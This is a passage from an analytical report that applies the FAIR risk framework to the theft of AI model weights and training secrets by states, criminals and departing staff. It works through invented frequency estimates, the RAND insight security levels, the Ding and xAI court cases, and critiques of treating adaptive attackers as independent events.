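- The number of attackers and the attempts each makes in a year, which together correspond to TEF.
- The probability of success, which corresponds to vulnerability.
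- The damage per attack, which corresponds to loss magnitude, although it falls on society as a whole.

For one of the nine models, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change each factor, discussed their disagreements, and then estimated again. Their answers varied much more for numbers of attackers, attempts and damage than for probabilities. Some of that difference is unavoidable because only probabilities are capped at 100%. But TEF and loss per theft are also the two inputs that most affect the states' result with today's controls, so an analyst who asks several experts about weights theft should expect a similar spread. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

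They also used language models to simulate experts. The models gave probabilities close to the human ones, but they often predicted a smaller effect from AI and gave narrower ranges, especially at higher levels of AI capability. A developer could get cheap estimates this way, but a model's narrower range is not evidence that the range is right.

### Testing forecasts against events

Resilience's *Frequency modeling alone can't validate a FAIR estimate* argues that FAIR has no built-in way to check whether a forecast was good. If a loss the analyst considered unlikely happens, the analyst can always say it was the rare case the estimate allowed for. Resilience sells its own risk models, so it has a commercial interest in the criticism, but the logic holds. Resilience proposes testing calibration across many organisations. If each has an estimated 10% chance of a loss in a year, about one in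 ten should have a loss that year.

That test would take too long for weights theft, because a record with no discovered thefts is weak evidence. At 0.3 state thefts per developer per year, the chance of such a record falls below 5% only after ten developer-years if developers discover every theft, or 40 if they discover a quarter of them. By then the models, the attackers and the defences would all have changed.

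The closest thing to a real test of LEF comes from Peters and Eian, who work for the Norwegian security company Mnemonic. They tested a machine learning model rather than analysts' estimates. They trained it on security data from 23 organisations and about 111,000 computers to predict which computers would appear in a security incident the following week. The training data always came from weeks before the one being predicted.

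The model predicted incidents well, giving a computer that had an incident a higher risk than one that didn't 90% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Its probabilities also matched the observed frequencies closely on average, though the match was much worse in one week than in the others. The reported accuracy of over 99.8% carries little information. Incidents affected only 0.134% of the weekly records, so a model that always predicted "no incident" would have been right about 99.87% of the time. Similarly, a forecaster who predicted every year that nobody would steal a developer's weights would usually be right.

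The study covers only 12 weeks, and its incidents were not always confirmed break-ins, but it shows that analysts can calibrate loss frequencies when they have enough events. The data included nearly 1,300 weekly records with an incident, and the strongest predictor of an incident was whether the same computer had had one the week before. No such record exists for weight theft. Peters and Eian also found that the total number of incidents varied far more than it would have if computers were hit independently. They warn that assuming independence may understate the chance of a very bad outcome. The state calculation above also assumes that campaigns are independent.

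### "At best, a guess"

Banks were early users of FAIR, and some of their risk managers have doubted it for years. Osborn, in *Modelling cyber risk*, a Risk.net article from before the EU's data protection rules took effect in 2018, called it the most common approach to quantifying cyber threats among banks. The article quotes Rohan Amin, then JP Morgan's chief information security officer, who described modelling the loss from a particular cyber event as "at best, a guess". A senior risk manager gave three reasons why frequency is so hard to estimate:

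- Controls are only as good as the weakest link, for example an employee who turns off anti-virus software to open an attachment.
- A bank with a reputation for strong security may attract fewer attacks even if its defences are poor.
- A bank can't model its exposure to an attack through a flaw nobody knows about.

All three apply to model weights, but reputation probably matters less against states, which want the leading models no matter who holds them. Unknown flaws are a bigger problem against states.

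Jack Jones, FAIR's inventor, answered this kind of doubt at a conference for risk managers. *Precise cyber modelling 'a pipe dream', expert says* (Risk.net) reports that he urged banks to "get over this notion of precision" and aim for accuracy. The Open Group makes the same distinction, calling an estimate accurate if its range contains the true value and precise if the range is narrow. In its example of a Boeing 787's wingspan, "exactly 107 feet" is precise but wrong, while "between 1 and 1,000 feet" is accurate but too wide to be useful.

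The FAIR Institute's *Analysts Guide to Cyber Risk Data Sources* (2025) gives the aim as reducing uncertainty enough to support a decision, rather than predicting the future. In the institute's *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, an analyst answers a sceptic who calls the numbers guesswork by asking how the sceptic chooses a risk rating now. A red or yellow label also rests on judgement, and FAIR at least makes the analyst write the judgement down. This is a good argument for FAIR over unexplained labels, but it is not evidence that the numbers are accurate. The institute's *4 tips to reality check a FAIR quantitative risk analysis* concedes that an analysis is only as reliable as the analyst behind it.

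Jones's answer works for some decisions about weights but not others. The Open Group calls an estimate "usefully precise" when more precision wouldn't change the decision. The invented estimate is precise enough to decide whether states or criminals deserve more of the security budget. Even with one state campaign every ten years and a loss of $0.6 billion, the expected loss from states is $60 million a year, about twice that from criminals. The estimate isn't precise enough to decide whether to spend $100 million a year on the smaller upgrade, because a plausible change in TCap reverses the answer.

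FAIR's popularity does not show that its estimates are accurate. The FAIR Institute's *What 400 Cyber Risk Leaders Told About Future of Cyber Risk Management* reports that 27% of organisations in its 2026 survey use FAIR and 31% plan to. The combined 58% is up from 46% in 2025. These figures probably overstate wider use, since the institute warned in *Interpreting Maturity* that respondents to its 2025 survey were ahead of most organisations.

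### FAIR analyses of AI

The FAIR Institute's main guidance on AI is a method called FAIR-AIR, set out in FAIR Institute's *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook*. Jacqueline Lebo of the security company Safe Security wrote it for organisations that are adopting generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. The analyst works through five steps:

1. Recognise which of five sources of risk apply.
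2. Identify loss scenarios for each, in terms of threat, asset and effect.
3. Quantify the scenarios with FAIR, using the organisation's own data or industry data.
4. Find the main drivers of the risk and decide which to treat. For cyberattacks, one driver could be how often staff with access to sensitive data click on phishing links.
5. Compare the options and choose.

The five sources are "shadow" AI (tools that staff use without approval), building one's own foundational language model, hosting on language models, managed language models, and active cyberattack. The playbook's sample result is a 5% chance in the next year that employees leak sensitive company information through a language model, at a cost of $5 million. The average loss is therefore $250,000 a year, less than a hundredth of that in the criminal scenario above.

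The sample gives a single probability and a single loss, without the ranges that FAIR normally requires. It also describes the leaky model as open-source and gives ChatGPT, a closed service, as the example. These are small faults in an illustration, but the subject is further from weights theft than the title suggests, because the company's data escapes through somebody else's model. An analyst at an AI developer would start from the second source, creating a model, and the institute's summary of the playbook includes no scenario in which that model is stolen.

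Companies have also applied FAIR to their own use of AI. According to the institute, the analysts Taylor Maze and Tyler Britton explained at its 2023 conference how they had started such work at Dropbox. They began with NIST's AI risk framework and narrowed it down to scenarios they could analyse. They advised concentrating on probable causes of harm rather than potential ones, which they considered even more important while the effects of AI are poorly understood. Analysts who apply this advice to model weights still have to judge whether a top-priority state operation is probable or only possible, which is hard.

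No FAIR analysis of model weight theft appears to have been published, although a developer, insurer or government may well have done one privately. The nearest public work, by Murray and colleagues, combines similar factors in a similar simulation. In its scenarios, such as ransomware and infrastructure disruption, attackers use AI as a tool, so it does not estimate the frequency of attacks that target the model itself or the losses from them.

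## Estimating the theft of research secrets

An analyst can apply the same factors to an asset that isn't a file, such as a developer's training method. Nobody can list every place where a method exists, so most of the estimate is harder. But methods probably leak often enough for the analyst to count losses per year, and the developer's staff records supply some of the inputs.

### What the asset is

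Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call research secrets "algorithmic insights" and define them as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They distinguish three groups:

- **Training:** the model's architecture, or ways of selecting and cleaning data.
- **Post-training:** cheap improvements to a finished model, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings of the model's answers.
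- **Running the model:** ways to make it faster, cheaper or more capable when it answers.

The definition leaves out weights, raw datasets and public knowledge about machine learning.

Each scenario should name one secret, because some secrets leak more easily than others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list four properties that affect how hard a secret is to protect: how complex it is, how many staff need it, where it exists, and whether outsiders can infer it from the product. They find no strong link between a secret's value and how easy it is to defend. Participants in their workshop noted that an idea as important as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

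A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months.

### How RAND's researchers studied leaks

The study draws mainly on a May 2025 workshop in San Francisco and related worksheets, which together involved 20 experts, and on interviews with eight experts. Participants gave yes-or-no ratings of whether each attacker tier could carry out each type of attack, and of how well security measures would counter it. The researchers converted the answers to five-point scores and compared the attacker scores with the security scores to find security levels that were too weak or too strong.

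The list has 44 types of attack in the same nine categories that RAND used for weights. Of these, 38 come from the weights study. The six new ones are surveillance from outside the building, surveillance from inside it, looking over someone's shoulder, drawing secrets out of staff in conversation, former employees, and poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets.

Only one of the 20 experts had a background in AI research, compared with four each in security engineering and security leadership. The ratings therefore mostly reflect how security specialists think secrets leak, and AI researchers may know better what their peers at different companies tell each other. The study also does not estimate the cost of a stolen secret, so it helps with the frequency side of a FAIR analysis but not with loss magnitude.

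### Contact and attempts

Everyone who knows a research secret comes into contact with it in their daily work. If 300 people use a secret method on 250 days a year, they make 75,000 contacts, but this number is almost no help in estimating theft. A more useful number is the count of occasions when the secret could pass to an outsider, such as job interviews, departures, conference talks and dinners with friends at other companies.

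An attempt to steal a research secret can be a single question or a glance at a laptop on a train. A limit on outgoing data that would delay a terabyte of weights by 93 days would delay a ten-kilobyte description of a method by less than a tenth of a second, and someone who remembers the method doesn't need the network.

Some research secrets are lost by accident. The workshop's participants treated human intelligence, meaning the recruitment, pressuring and questioning of people, as the most serious category, but they also worried about staff who give secrets away in casual conversation. Open FAIR would class an unintended disclosure as an error. It needs its own scenario, because the threat of punishment does little to stop someone who doesn't realise they are revealing anything. The developer's own AI tools can also disclose secrets by accident, for example when a coding assistant with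 access to the whole codebase shows an employee material from a restricted project.

### Resistance depends on people

Experts rated several attacks as feasible even for amateurs (OC1), including exploiting misconfigured systems or exposed passwords, social engineering, and using former employees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that these attacks succeed mainly because of the defender's failures, so the attacker needs little skill.

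FAIR's comparison of capability and resistance percentiles is less useful if amateurs can steal research secrets, because resistance strength is then close to zero and vulnerability is close to 100% for every attacker. But most people who leave a company probably never pass on its secrets. Their reluctance keeps losses down, and FAIR counts it under probability of action. An estimate like this fits O-RA's "unstable" label, since losses are rare only because few people try.

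Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), each matched to the attacker tier with the same number. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it and those RAND set out for protecting weights at the same level.

| Level | Examples of what it adds for research secrets |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | Software that detects intruders on important computers |
| ISL2 | Sharing only with teams that need the secret, and formal exit procedures for leavers |
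| ISL3 | Separate compartments with their own confidentiality agreements, screening of new staff, monitoring of staff behaviour, no personal devices for research |
| ISL4 | Rooms shielded against radio and sound leaks, remote work only from approved places, strict travel rules, reporting of relationships |
| ISL5 | Fully isolated networks, government-style vetting, no remote work on the secrets, living quarters on site, nobody with access to two top compartments |

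According to the study, an ordinary company could reach ISL3, though its staff would notice the restrictions. ISL4 and ISL5 would change how a developer works and might require government help. The experts from the intelligence world mostly thought shielded rooms were essential against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the cost.

Compartments are the study's central recommendation because they limit how much any one person can reveal. They work best for a large system that a developer can divide among teams. A trick that can be explained in two sentences can't be divided, so the only option is to tell fewer people. Compartments also slow research, which often depends on combining ideas from several teams.

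A developer can choose different security levels for its weights and its research secrets. The study's example is a company that protects its weights against leading state attackers (level 4) but keeps its research secrets at ISL2, because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights.

### A frequency instead of a probability

Suppose 300 people know a method, 10% of them leave each year, and 5% of those who leave take it to a rival. All three figures are invented.

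300 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 1.5 losses a year

LEF was the probability of a first theft for weights, but a frequency makes sense for research secrets because each departing employee may take the method to a different rival, and each new rival adds to the developer's loss. If departures are independent, there is a 78% chance of at least one loss in a year and a 44% chance of two or more.

The developer can take the first input from its access lists and the second from its personnel records. Only the 5% is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it.

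| Case | People who know | Leave each year | Carry it to a rival | Losses a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 300 | 10% | 5% | 1.5 |
| Few leavers talk | 300 | 10% | 1% | 0.3 |
| Many leavers talk | 300 | 10% | 20% | 6 |
| Half as many people leave | 300 | 5% | 5% | 0.75 |
| Only 60 people know | 60 | 10% | 5% | 0.3 |

The result varies by a factor of 20 depending on the guess. Sharing a secret with 60 people instead of 300 still cuts losses by 80% whichever guess is right, so the analyst can compare controls without resolving the weakest input. The 80% figure assumes that the 60 are no more likely to leave or talk than the others. That may be wrong, because the core team on an important method may be the people rivals most want to hire.

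The calculation also omits people who stay. If each of the 300 discusses work with outsiders ten times a year, and one conversation in 1,000 reveals the method, these conversations add three losses a year, twice as many as departures cause.

### A loss that arrives slowly, or never

A trade secret is lost as soon as it is stolen, but The Open Group notes that the loss may never have an impact. The impact of losing a training method depends on how soon a rival would have found it anyway.

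Suppose there are five rivals, the 1.5 leaks a year are spread evenly among them, and each rival would discover the method independently after a year on average. Each rival then receives leaks at a rate of 0.3 a year and makes the discovery at a rate of 1 a year. The chance that a given rival learns the method from a leak first, and does so in the first year, is:

0.3 / 1.3 × (1 − e^(−1.3)) ≈ 17%

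The first term is the share of cases in which the leak comes before the rival's own discovery of the method, and the second is the chance that either happens within the year. Across five rivals, this gives about 0.84 useful leaks. The other leaks go to companies that already have the method.

If the developer loses $20 million for each month a rival gains, and a leak saves the rival an average of 12 months, each useful leak costs $240 million. The loss from the first year's leaks is about $200 million. Simply multiplying 1.5 by $240 million would give $360 million.

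The estimate depends even more on how long the secret would have lasted. If rivals would find the method in three months on average, fewer leaks are useful and each costs only $60 million, so the total falls to about $21 million. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some insights give an advantage for only weeks and others for years, which is another reason to analyse secrets one at a time.

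Loss can also be partial. A departing employee may remember that a method works but not the settings it needs, which still saves the rival from testing the alternatives. An incomplete account of a method may therefore be valuable, unlike an incomplete copy of the weights. The analyst can adjust loss magnitude to reflect this. If the average departing employee conveys 40% of the method's value, the $200 million becomes $80 million.

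### Theft and lawful know-how

Employees who leave are legally entitled to much of what they take with them. US law protects information as a trade secret only if it has value because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Employees may generally use their skills and experience in a new job, and California, where several leading developers are based, does not enforce most noncompete agreements.

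In the example, 30 people leave each year. If half of them join rivals, 15 people lawfully bring general know-how to a competitor, while on average only 1.5 bring the secret method. The developer may lose more from the lost know-how than from the stolen method. The analyst should estimate the two losses separately because different controls apply. A lawsuit can't stop an engineer from using general skills at a new job, but better pay might persuade the engineer to stay.

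Secrets are hard to distinguish from good practice when they are in someone's head. Copying files leaves evidence, but an engineer who suggests a familiar approach at a new employer may not know whether it is a secret. Weak protection makes leaks more likely and makes it harder for the developer to convince a court that the information was secret.

### The Ding prosecution

The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes how he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages covered Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. Ding was discussing a senior job with one Chinese company by around June 2022, later founded another, and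 told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by adapting Google's designs. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later.

The charges changed a good deal before the case reached sentencing:

- **March 2024:** A grand jury indicted him on four counts of trade secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*.
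- **February 2025:** A new indictment charged seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intent to benefit a foreign government.
- **29 January 2026:** A jury convicted him on all 14 counts.
- **20 August 2026:** Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports his finding that there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stood.
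- **1 September 2026:** Chhabria sentenced him to 12 months minus one day, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, above the standard range of zero to six months.

The judge also ordered restitution of more than $189,000. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* gives the additional fine as $25,000, while Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives $2,500. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the espionage ruling, according to Amar Ujala (2026), a Hindi-language newspaper.

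The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that in October 2026 the US government also sanctioned Ding's start-up, Zhisuan, as well as the venture firm MiraclePlus and three affiliates for allegedly financing it. MiraclePlus denies investing. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) describes this as the second use of a US law on trade secret theft and the first against Chinese entities. A week later China's commerce ministry published draft rules that would let it penalise foreign entities for infringing Chinese trade secrets. Sanctions like these could reduce the number of buyers for a stolen secret, and so lower what an insider expects to gain from taking it.

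### xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI

In September 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that eight former xAI employees had taken confidential information, including source code for the Grok chatbot, when they left to join OpenAI. xAI had sued one former employee a month earlier, according to Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI in February 2026 but allowed xAI to revise its complaint. Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft* quotes her reasoning that xAI had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI induced the employees to steal, or that they used stolen secrets after joining OpenAI. She permanently dismissed the revised complaint on 15 June. According to Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*,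 xAI had failed to show that the engineer Xuechen Li disclosed its secrets in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him.

The ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct as xAI alleged it, and it doesn't settle whether any employee took anything. An analyst shouldn't assume that all eight departures involved theft, or that none did. The dispute shows how hard it is for a company to build a case against a recruiter from suspicions about a recruiting talk.

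### What court cases can tell an analyst

About 19 months passed between Ding's first upload and his resignation, so an exit procedure would have come too late to stop the uploads, though it might have caught the final download. Monitoring of staff behaviour, which the RAND study introduces at ISL3, would have had much longer to detect the theft. An analyst who counts only departures will also date such losses too late.

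The case is much weaker evidence about cost. The restitution order is far below what a competitor might gain from Google's designs, but a court can only order repayment of proven losses. Ding's lawyers say Zhisuan is defunct, so if no one else used the files, Google's competitive loss may be close to zero. The case also shows how uncertain the choice of scenario can be. Under the espionage ruling, the theft belongs in the scenario for insiders acting for themselves, but a successful appeal could move it towards the state scenario.

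Prosecutors mostly catch people who leave a trail. Ding, a former Google engineer, put hundreds of files in an account he controlled and advertised his Google experience to investors. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Judge Chhabria's August ruling that the evidence showed a theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", although at sentencing he called it systematic and brazen. An engineer who memorised a method and explained it to a new team would have left almost no evidence.

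Court records therefore can't supply the missing 5%. If a developer loses a method 1.5 times a year and 2% of those losses lead to a public case, it should expect about one case every 33 years. A developer can therefore infer almost nothing about how often leaks happen from never having been to court over one.

The "canary trap", one of the measures at ISL4, could produce better data. The developer gives different groups slightly different false details and watches for them to appear in a rival's paper or product. A match would reveal the leak and which group it came from. The trap misses any rival that uses a stolen method without publishing it, so the count of leaks would still be a minimum.

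## State attackers who adapt to the defence

The Open Group writes in O-RT that the Open FAIR risk factors "are assumed to be independently identically distributed", and repeats this in O-RA. "Independent" means that knowing one factor doesn't help the analyst predict another. "Identically distributed" presumably means that every draw of one factor comes from the same distribution, so the tenth attempt has the same odds of success as the first. It can't mean that different factors share a distribution, since TEF is a number of events per year and vulnerability is a probability.

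This roughly describes accidents and opportunistic crime, but not an intelligence service that studies a developer's security, fails to get the weights and returns with a different plan.

### What the multiplication assumes

Multiplying TEF by a vulnerability calculated from TCap and RS gives the right frequency of theft by states if three premises hold:

1. How often states try does not depend on how strong the controls are.
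2. A state fixes its capability before the attempt begins.
3. Attempts resemble one another, and the result of one does not affect the next.

States study a target before they attack it, so how often they attack may depend on its controls. A state that fails may also try again, while one that succeeds has no need to, so stronger controls can either reduce or increase the number of attempts. A defender of FAIR can reply that the analyst estimates threat event frequency with the present controls in place, so the estimate already includes their effect on attackers. This reply works for a forecast, but it fails when the analyst raises resistance strength in O-RA's last stage, to see what a new control would save, and leaves threat event frequency unchanged.

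The premise about capability is doubtful because a government can decide how much force to use after learning how much it needs. For example, it can turn a stalled OC4 operation into an OC5 one. The best defence of FAIR is that The Open Group includes persistence in TCap, so the analyst can widen the range to allow for escalation. However, the simulation draws TCap separately from RS, so the extra force is added at random instead of to the campaigns that would otherwise fail. The worked estimate gave a vulnerability of 0.275 for states after the larger security upgrade. If the government escalates half of its failing campaigns and escalation always works, vulnerability rises to 0.275 + 0.725 × 0.5, or about 64%.

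The assumption that attempts resemble one another is reasonable for criminals, because many unrelated groups make them. But few states can run a serious campaign against an AI developer, and the same team may make several attempts, learning from each one. The analyst can account for this learning by treating a state's whole effort against one model as a single attempt, which needs only one probability. That probability is even harder to check than the one for a campaign, because a red-team test is much shorter than an effort lasting years.

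A more general defence of FAIR is that two factors can depend on each other across all attackers and still be nearly independent within a narrow enough scenario. The Open Group's O-RA makes the independence assumption while explaining how to limit a scenario's scope. The defence therefore depends on whether the analyst can make the scenario narrow enough.

### A state whose priorities are unknown

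Suppose a developer thinks its model is equally likely to be a high or a low priority for a state. A high-priority target faces more campaigns, each with more people and money behind it.

| | High priority | Low priority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns per year (TEF) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Vulnerability | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.275 |
| Thefts per year | 0.3 | 0.005 | 0.153 |

Multiplying the two averages gives 0.35 × 0.275 = 0.096 thefts a year. The true average is 0.153, about 1.6 times higher. The product misses the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together:

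Average of TEF × vulnerability = average TEF × average vulnerability + covariance

The covariance here is 0.056, which makes up the difference. (It is a coincidence that the average vulnerability equals the 0.275 from the worked estimate.)

An analyst can avoid this error by estimating vulnerability as the share of campaigns that succeed. Most campaigns happen when the developer is a high priority, so that share is 0.153 / 0.35, or 44%, and 0.35 × 44% gives the correct 0.153. Unless the analyst words the question carefully, an expert is likely to estimate how well the developer would resist a state on average, rather than how well it resists the states that actually attack. A simulation that draws TEF and vulnerability from separate ranges will repeat this mistake thousands of times.

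Dependence can also make the estimate too high. An insurer might cover a leading developer that faces 0.6 campaigns a year with a vulnerability of 0.05, and a small one that faces 0.1 with a vulnerability of 0.5. The averages are the same as before, so multiplying them still gives 0.096 thefts a year per company, but the true figure is 0.04.

### Three campaigns against the same developer

Suppose a state is willing to run up to three campaigns in a year against a developer with the larger upgrade, and the first has a 27.5% chance of success. The chance that the state gets the weights depends on what happens after a failure.

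| Assumption | Chance of success in each campaign, if the earlier ones failed | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns are independent | 27.5%, 27.5%, 27.5% | 62% |
| Every campaign meets the same obstacle | 27.5%, 0%, 0% | 27.5% |
| The attacker learns | 27.5%, 45%, 60% | 84% |
| The defender learns | 27.5%, 20%, 10% | 48% |

If the attacker learns, for example, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.725 × 0.55 × 0.4, or 84%.

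In the second row, the 27.5% describes the analyst's uncertainty about whether the state can defeat these controls. Repeating the campaign doesn't change whether it can. The simulation in the worked estimate gives 58%, between the first two rows, because it draws one RS for the whole year but a new TCap for each campaign. It therefore allows for controls that stay strong all year, but treats one state's three campaigns as the work of three unrelated states.

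The value of the upgrade depends on the choice of row. Today every state in the worked estimate gets in at the first attempt, at an average cost of $0.9 billion a year. If states start 0.3 efforts a year to steal the weights and give up each one after three failed attempts, the upgrade saves about $650 million a year when every attempt meets the same obstacle, but only $340 million when attempts are independent and $140 million when the attacker learns. At $200 million a year, the upgrade would be worth buying in the first two cases but not the third.

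There are no public data on which row describes states. A developer could get some evidence from failed intrusions into its own systems by checking whether intruders who came back reused their old method or tried a new one. The fourth row depends largely on the developer, because a developer can learn only from the campaigns it detects.

### Criminals who give up and states that wait

The Open Group partly concedes that frequency depends on resistance. In O-RA, the probability of action depends partly on how much effort the attacker expects, which The Open Group explains as how vulnerable the asset appears to be. For example, an attacker who finds that a database is encrypted may make fewer attempts to get in. The Open Group also lists "hardening" among the deterrent controls, because many attackers are opportunists who move to easier targets. One control can therefore lower both TEF and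 vulnerability, and an analyst who adjusts only one of them understates the control's benefit.

This effect should be strong for criminals. An attacker breaks even when the chance of success times the value of a copy equals the cost of the effort plus the expected punishment. With the invented figures used earlier for the probability of action, a criminal group breaks even at a 15% chance of success and a state at 3%. A control that cuts the chance from 30% to 10% for both would stop the criminals from trying, but not the state. A state with good substitutes behaves more like the criminals. If it already gets 80% of the value elsewhere, its break-even point is also 15%.

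Some of the deterred criminals will attack another company, possibly a smaller AI developer. FAIR counts only the primary stakeholder's loss, so the analysis shows the whole reduction as a gain.

A state that wants one particular model can't get it from an easier target unless another company holds a copy, but it can change its route of attack or wait. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes an attacker who acts only when the chance of success that day reaches a chosen threshold. A more patient attacker sets a higher threshold, so it waits longer and is more likely to succeed when it attacks. The probability of success "given that an attack occurs" therefore depends on the attacker's patience, which the formula leaves out.

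Suppose the chance of stealing a developer's weights varies from month to month, depending on which software flaws its staff have not yet fixed, and is equally likely to take any value between 0% and 60%.

| | Attacks in a random month | Waits for a month with at least a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of attacking within the year | 100% | 89% |
| Average chance of success when it attacks | 30% | 55% |
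| Chance of theft in the year | 30% | 49% |

The patient state attacks slightly less often but steals the weights much more often. It has to know in which months the developer's protection is weak, which probably requires some existing access to the developer's network. Against a state with that access, the developer's protection in its weakest months matters more than its average protection.

### The dispute over terrorism risk

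Risk analysts had a similar argument about terrorism. After the September 2001 attacks, US agencies ranked targets with the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the damage. The formula has the same form as FAIR's TEF × vulnerability × loss magnitude, but FAIR uses frequencies and ranges, while the simplest versions of the terrorism formula use single scores.

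Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argued that the formula ignores correlations between its three terms, that the risks it produces can't simply be added together, and that its scores don't show how best to divide a security budget. He also considered the three terms ambiguous and subjective. His most general objection was that assigning probabilities directly to the actions of intelligent attackers can give mistaken estimates, and that analysts should instead model how attackers pursue their goals as they gain information. He recommended a two-level calculation, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses a defence with those responses in mind.

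At the request of the US Congress, the National Research Council reviewed how the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) estimated risk. Its *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found the formula suitable for breaking risk into parts, but "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism, because the three terms depend on one another and influence each other through feedback. The committee added that analysts could in principle estimate each term conditional on the others and still multiply them, which is the same correction that gives the 44% in the example of the unknown priority. It thought multiplication could not so easily represent feedback, where a choice about one factor changes another.

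The committee did not make this complaint about floods. Engineers can estimate how often a river reaches a given height and how likely a levee is to hold, and the river doesn't adapt to the levee. But the National Research Council noted that better flood protection encourages people to build on the flood plain, which increases the damage when a levee fails.

Ezell, Bennett and three colleagues defended the multiplication in 2010. In passages that Brown and Cox quote, they called expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk". They also argued that probabilities for terrorists are not fundamentally different from those for natural hazards or machines, because every probability is conditional on what the analyst currently knows.

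Brown and Cox replied with small counterexamples. In one, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood and the attacker learns the ranking. If he avoids the top two because the defender has prepared for them, and the bottom two because they are too difficult, he picks the third, so the attacks the experts ranked highest have zero probability. If he trusts the experts and picks the attack they rate most likely to succeed, even a random ranking would come true. This gives an AI developer a reason to guard its risk analysis, since a state that steals it learns which route to the weights the developer considers most vulnerable.

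Their main example works even if the attacker cannot see the analysis. An attacker can try plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance, but not both. Without protection, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting the toll of either to 200,000. The attacker may be able to find out beforehand whether a plan would work. The table gives the expected deaths calculated from these figures.

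| Defence | Attacker can't research | Attacker can research B | Attacker can research both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy against A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Heavy against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Light against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

A conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose plan B, because it is more likely to succeed, and recommends a heavy defence against it. This defence is the best choice only if the attacker can't do research. An attacker who can will switch to plan A whenever research shows that B would fail, so the light defence against both plans saves more lives.

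Brown and Cox also conclude that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans, because he then sometimes decides not to attack, but their own numbers don't support this. The chance of an attack falls from 100% to 72%, but all of the remaining attacks succeed, compared with 60% when the attacker has no information. In FAIR terms, TEF falls and LEF rises. A state that can rehearse a theft on a copy of the developer's software might likewise make fewer attempts but steal more.

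Ezell and a co-author answered that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples "lack proof that the methods would scale" to real analyses. Brown and Cox (2011) responded in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts can't take account of knowledge that only the attacker has, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They also quoted an evaluation of a US government system for forecasting crises. Simple models came close to the system's accuracy targets by assuming that current conditions would continue, and so missed every new conflict. A model that predicts weight theft from a developer's record of no past thefts would miss the first theft for the same reason.

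Both sides have a point, because they have different tasks in mind. A developer can reasonably state a probability that a state will steal its weights this year, given everything it knows and its present controls, and Ezell's argument applies to that number. But the number depends on those controls, so the developer can't hold part of it fixed while working out what different controls would save, and choosing controls is the main reason for breaking LEF into its parts in the FAIR tree. It also remains unclear how detailed the model should be. Brown and Cox call better analysis "easy", but the National Research Council criticised a complex DHS model of biological terrorism for needing far more expert estimates than knowledge of the subject could support. A detailed model of an intelligence service could easily have the same fault.

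### Estimating loss event frequency directly

The simplest fix is to estimate LEF directly, without estimating TEF and vulnerability. An expert's estimate that a state has a 15% chance of stealing the weights this year already allows, at least in principle, for the state learning, waiting and changing its route. This approach keeps FAIR's definition of risk, its loss magnitude branch and the simulation, and it follows The Open Group's advice to work as high in the tree as the data allow. But without the lower factors, the analyst can't calculate how much a new control would reduce risk and has to ask the expert for a second LEF estimate with the control in place.

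It also doesn't remove any dependence between frequency and loss. Suppose a theft costs the developer $5 billion if the state considers the model a high priority and $1 billion if it doesn't, because a government that wants the model more will also use it more widely. If thefts are as frequent as in the earlier example, multiplying the average frequency by the average loss of $3 billion gives $0.46 billion a year, but the true average annual loss is $0.75 billion.

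### Scenarios that state their conditions

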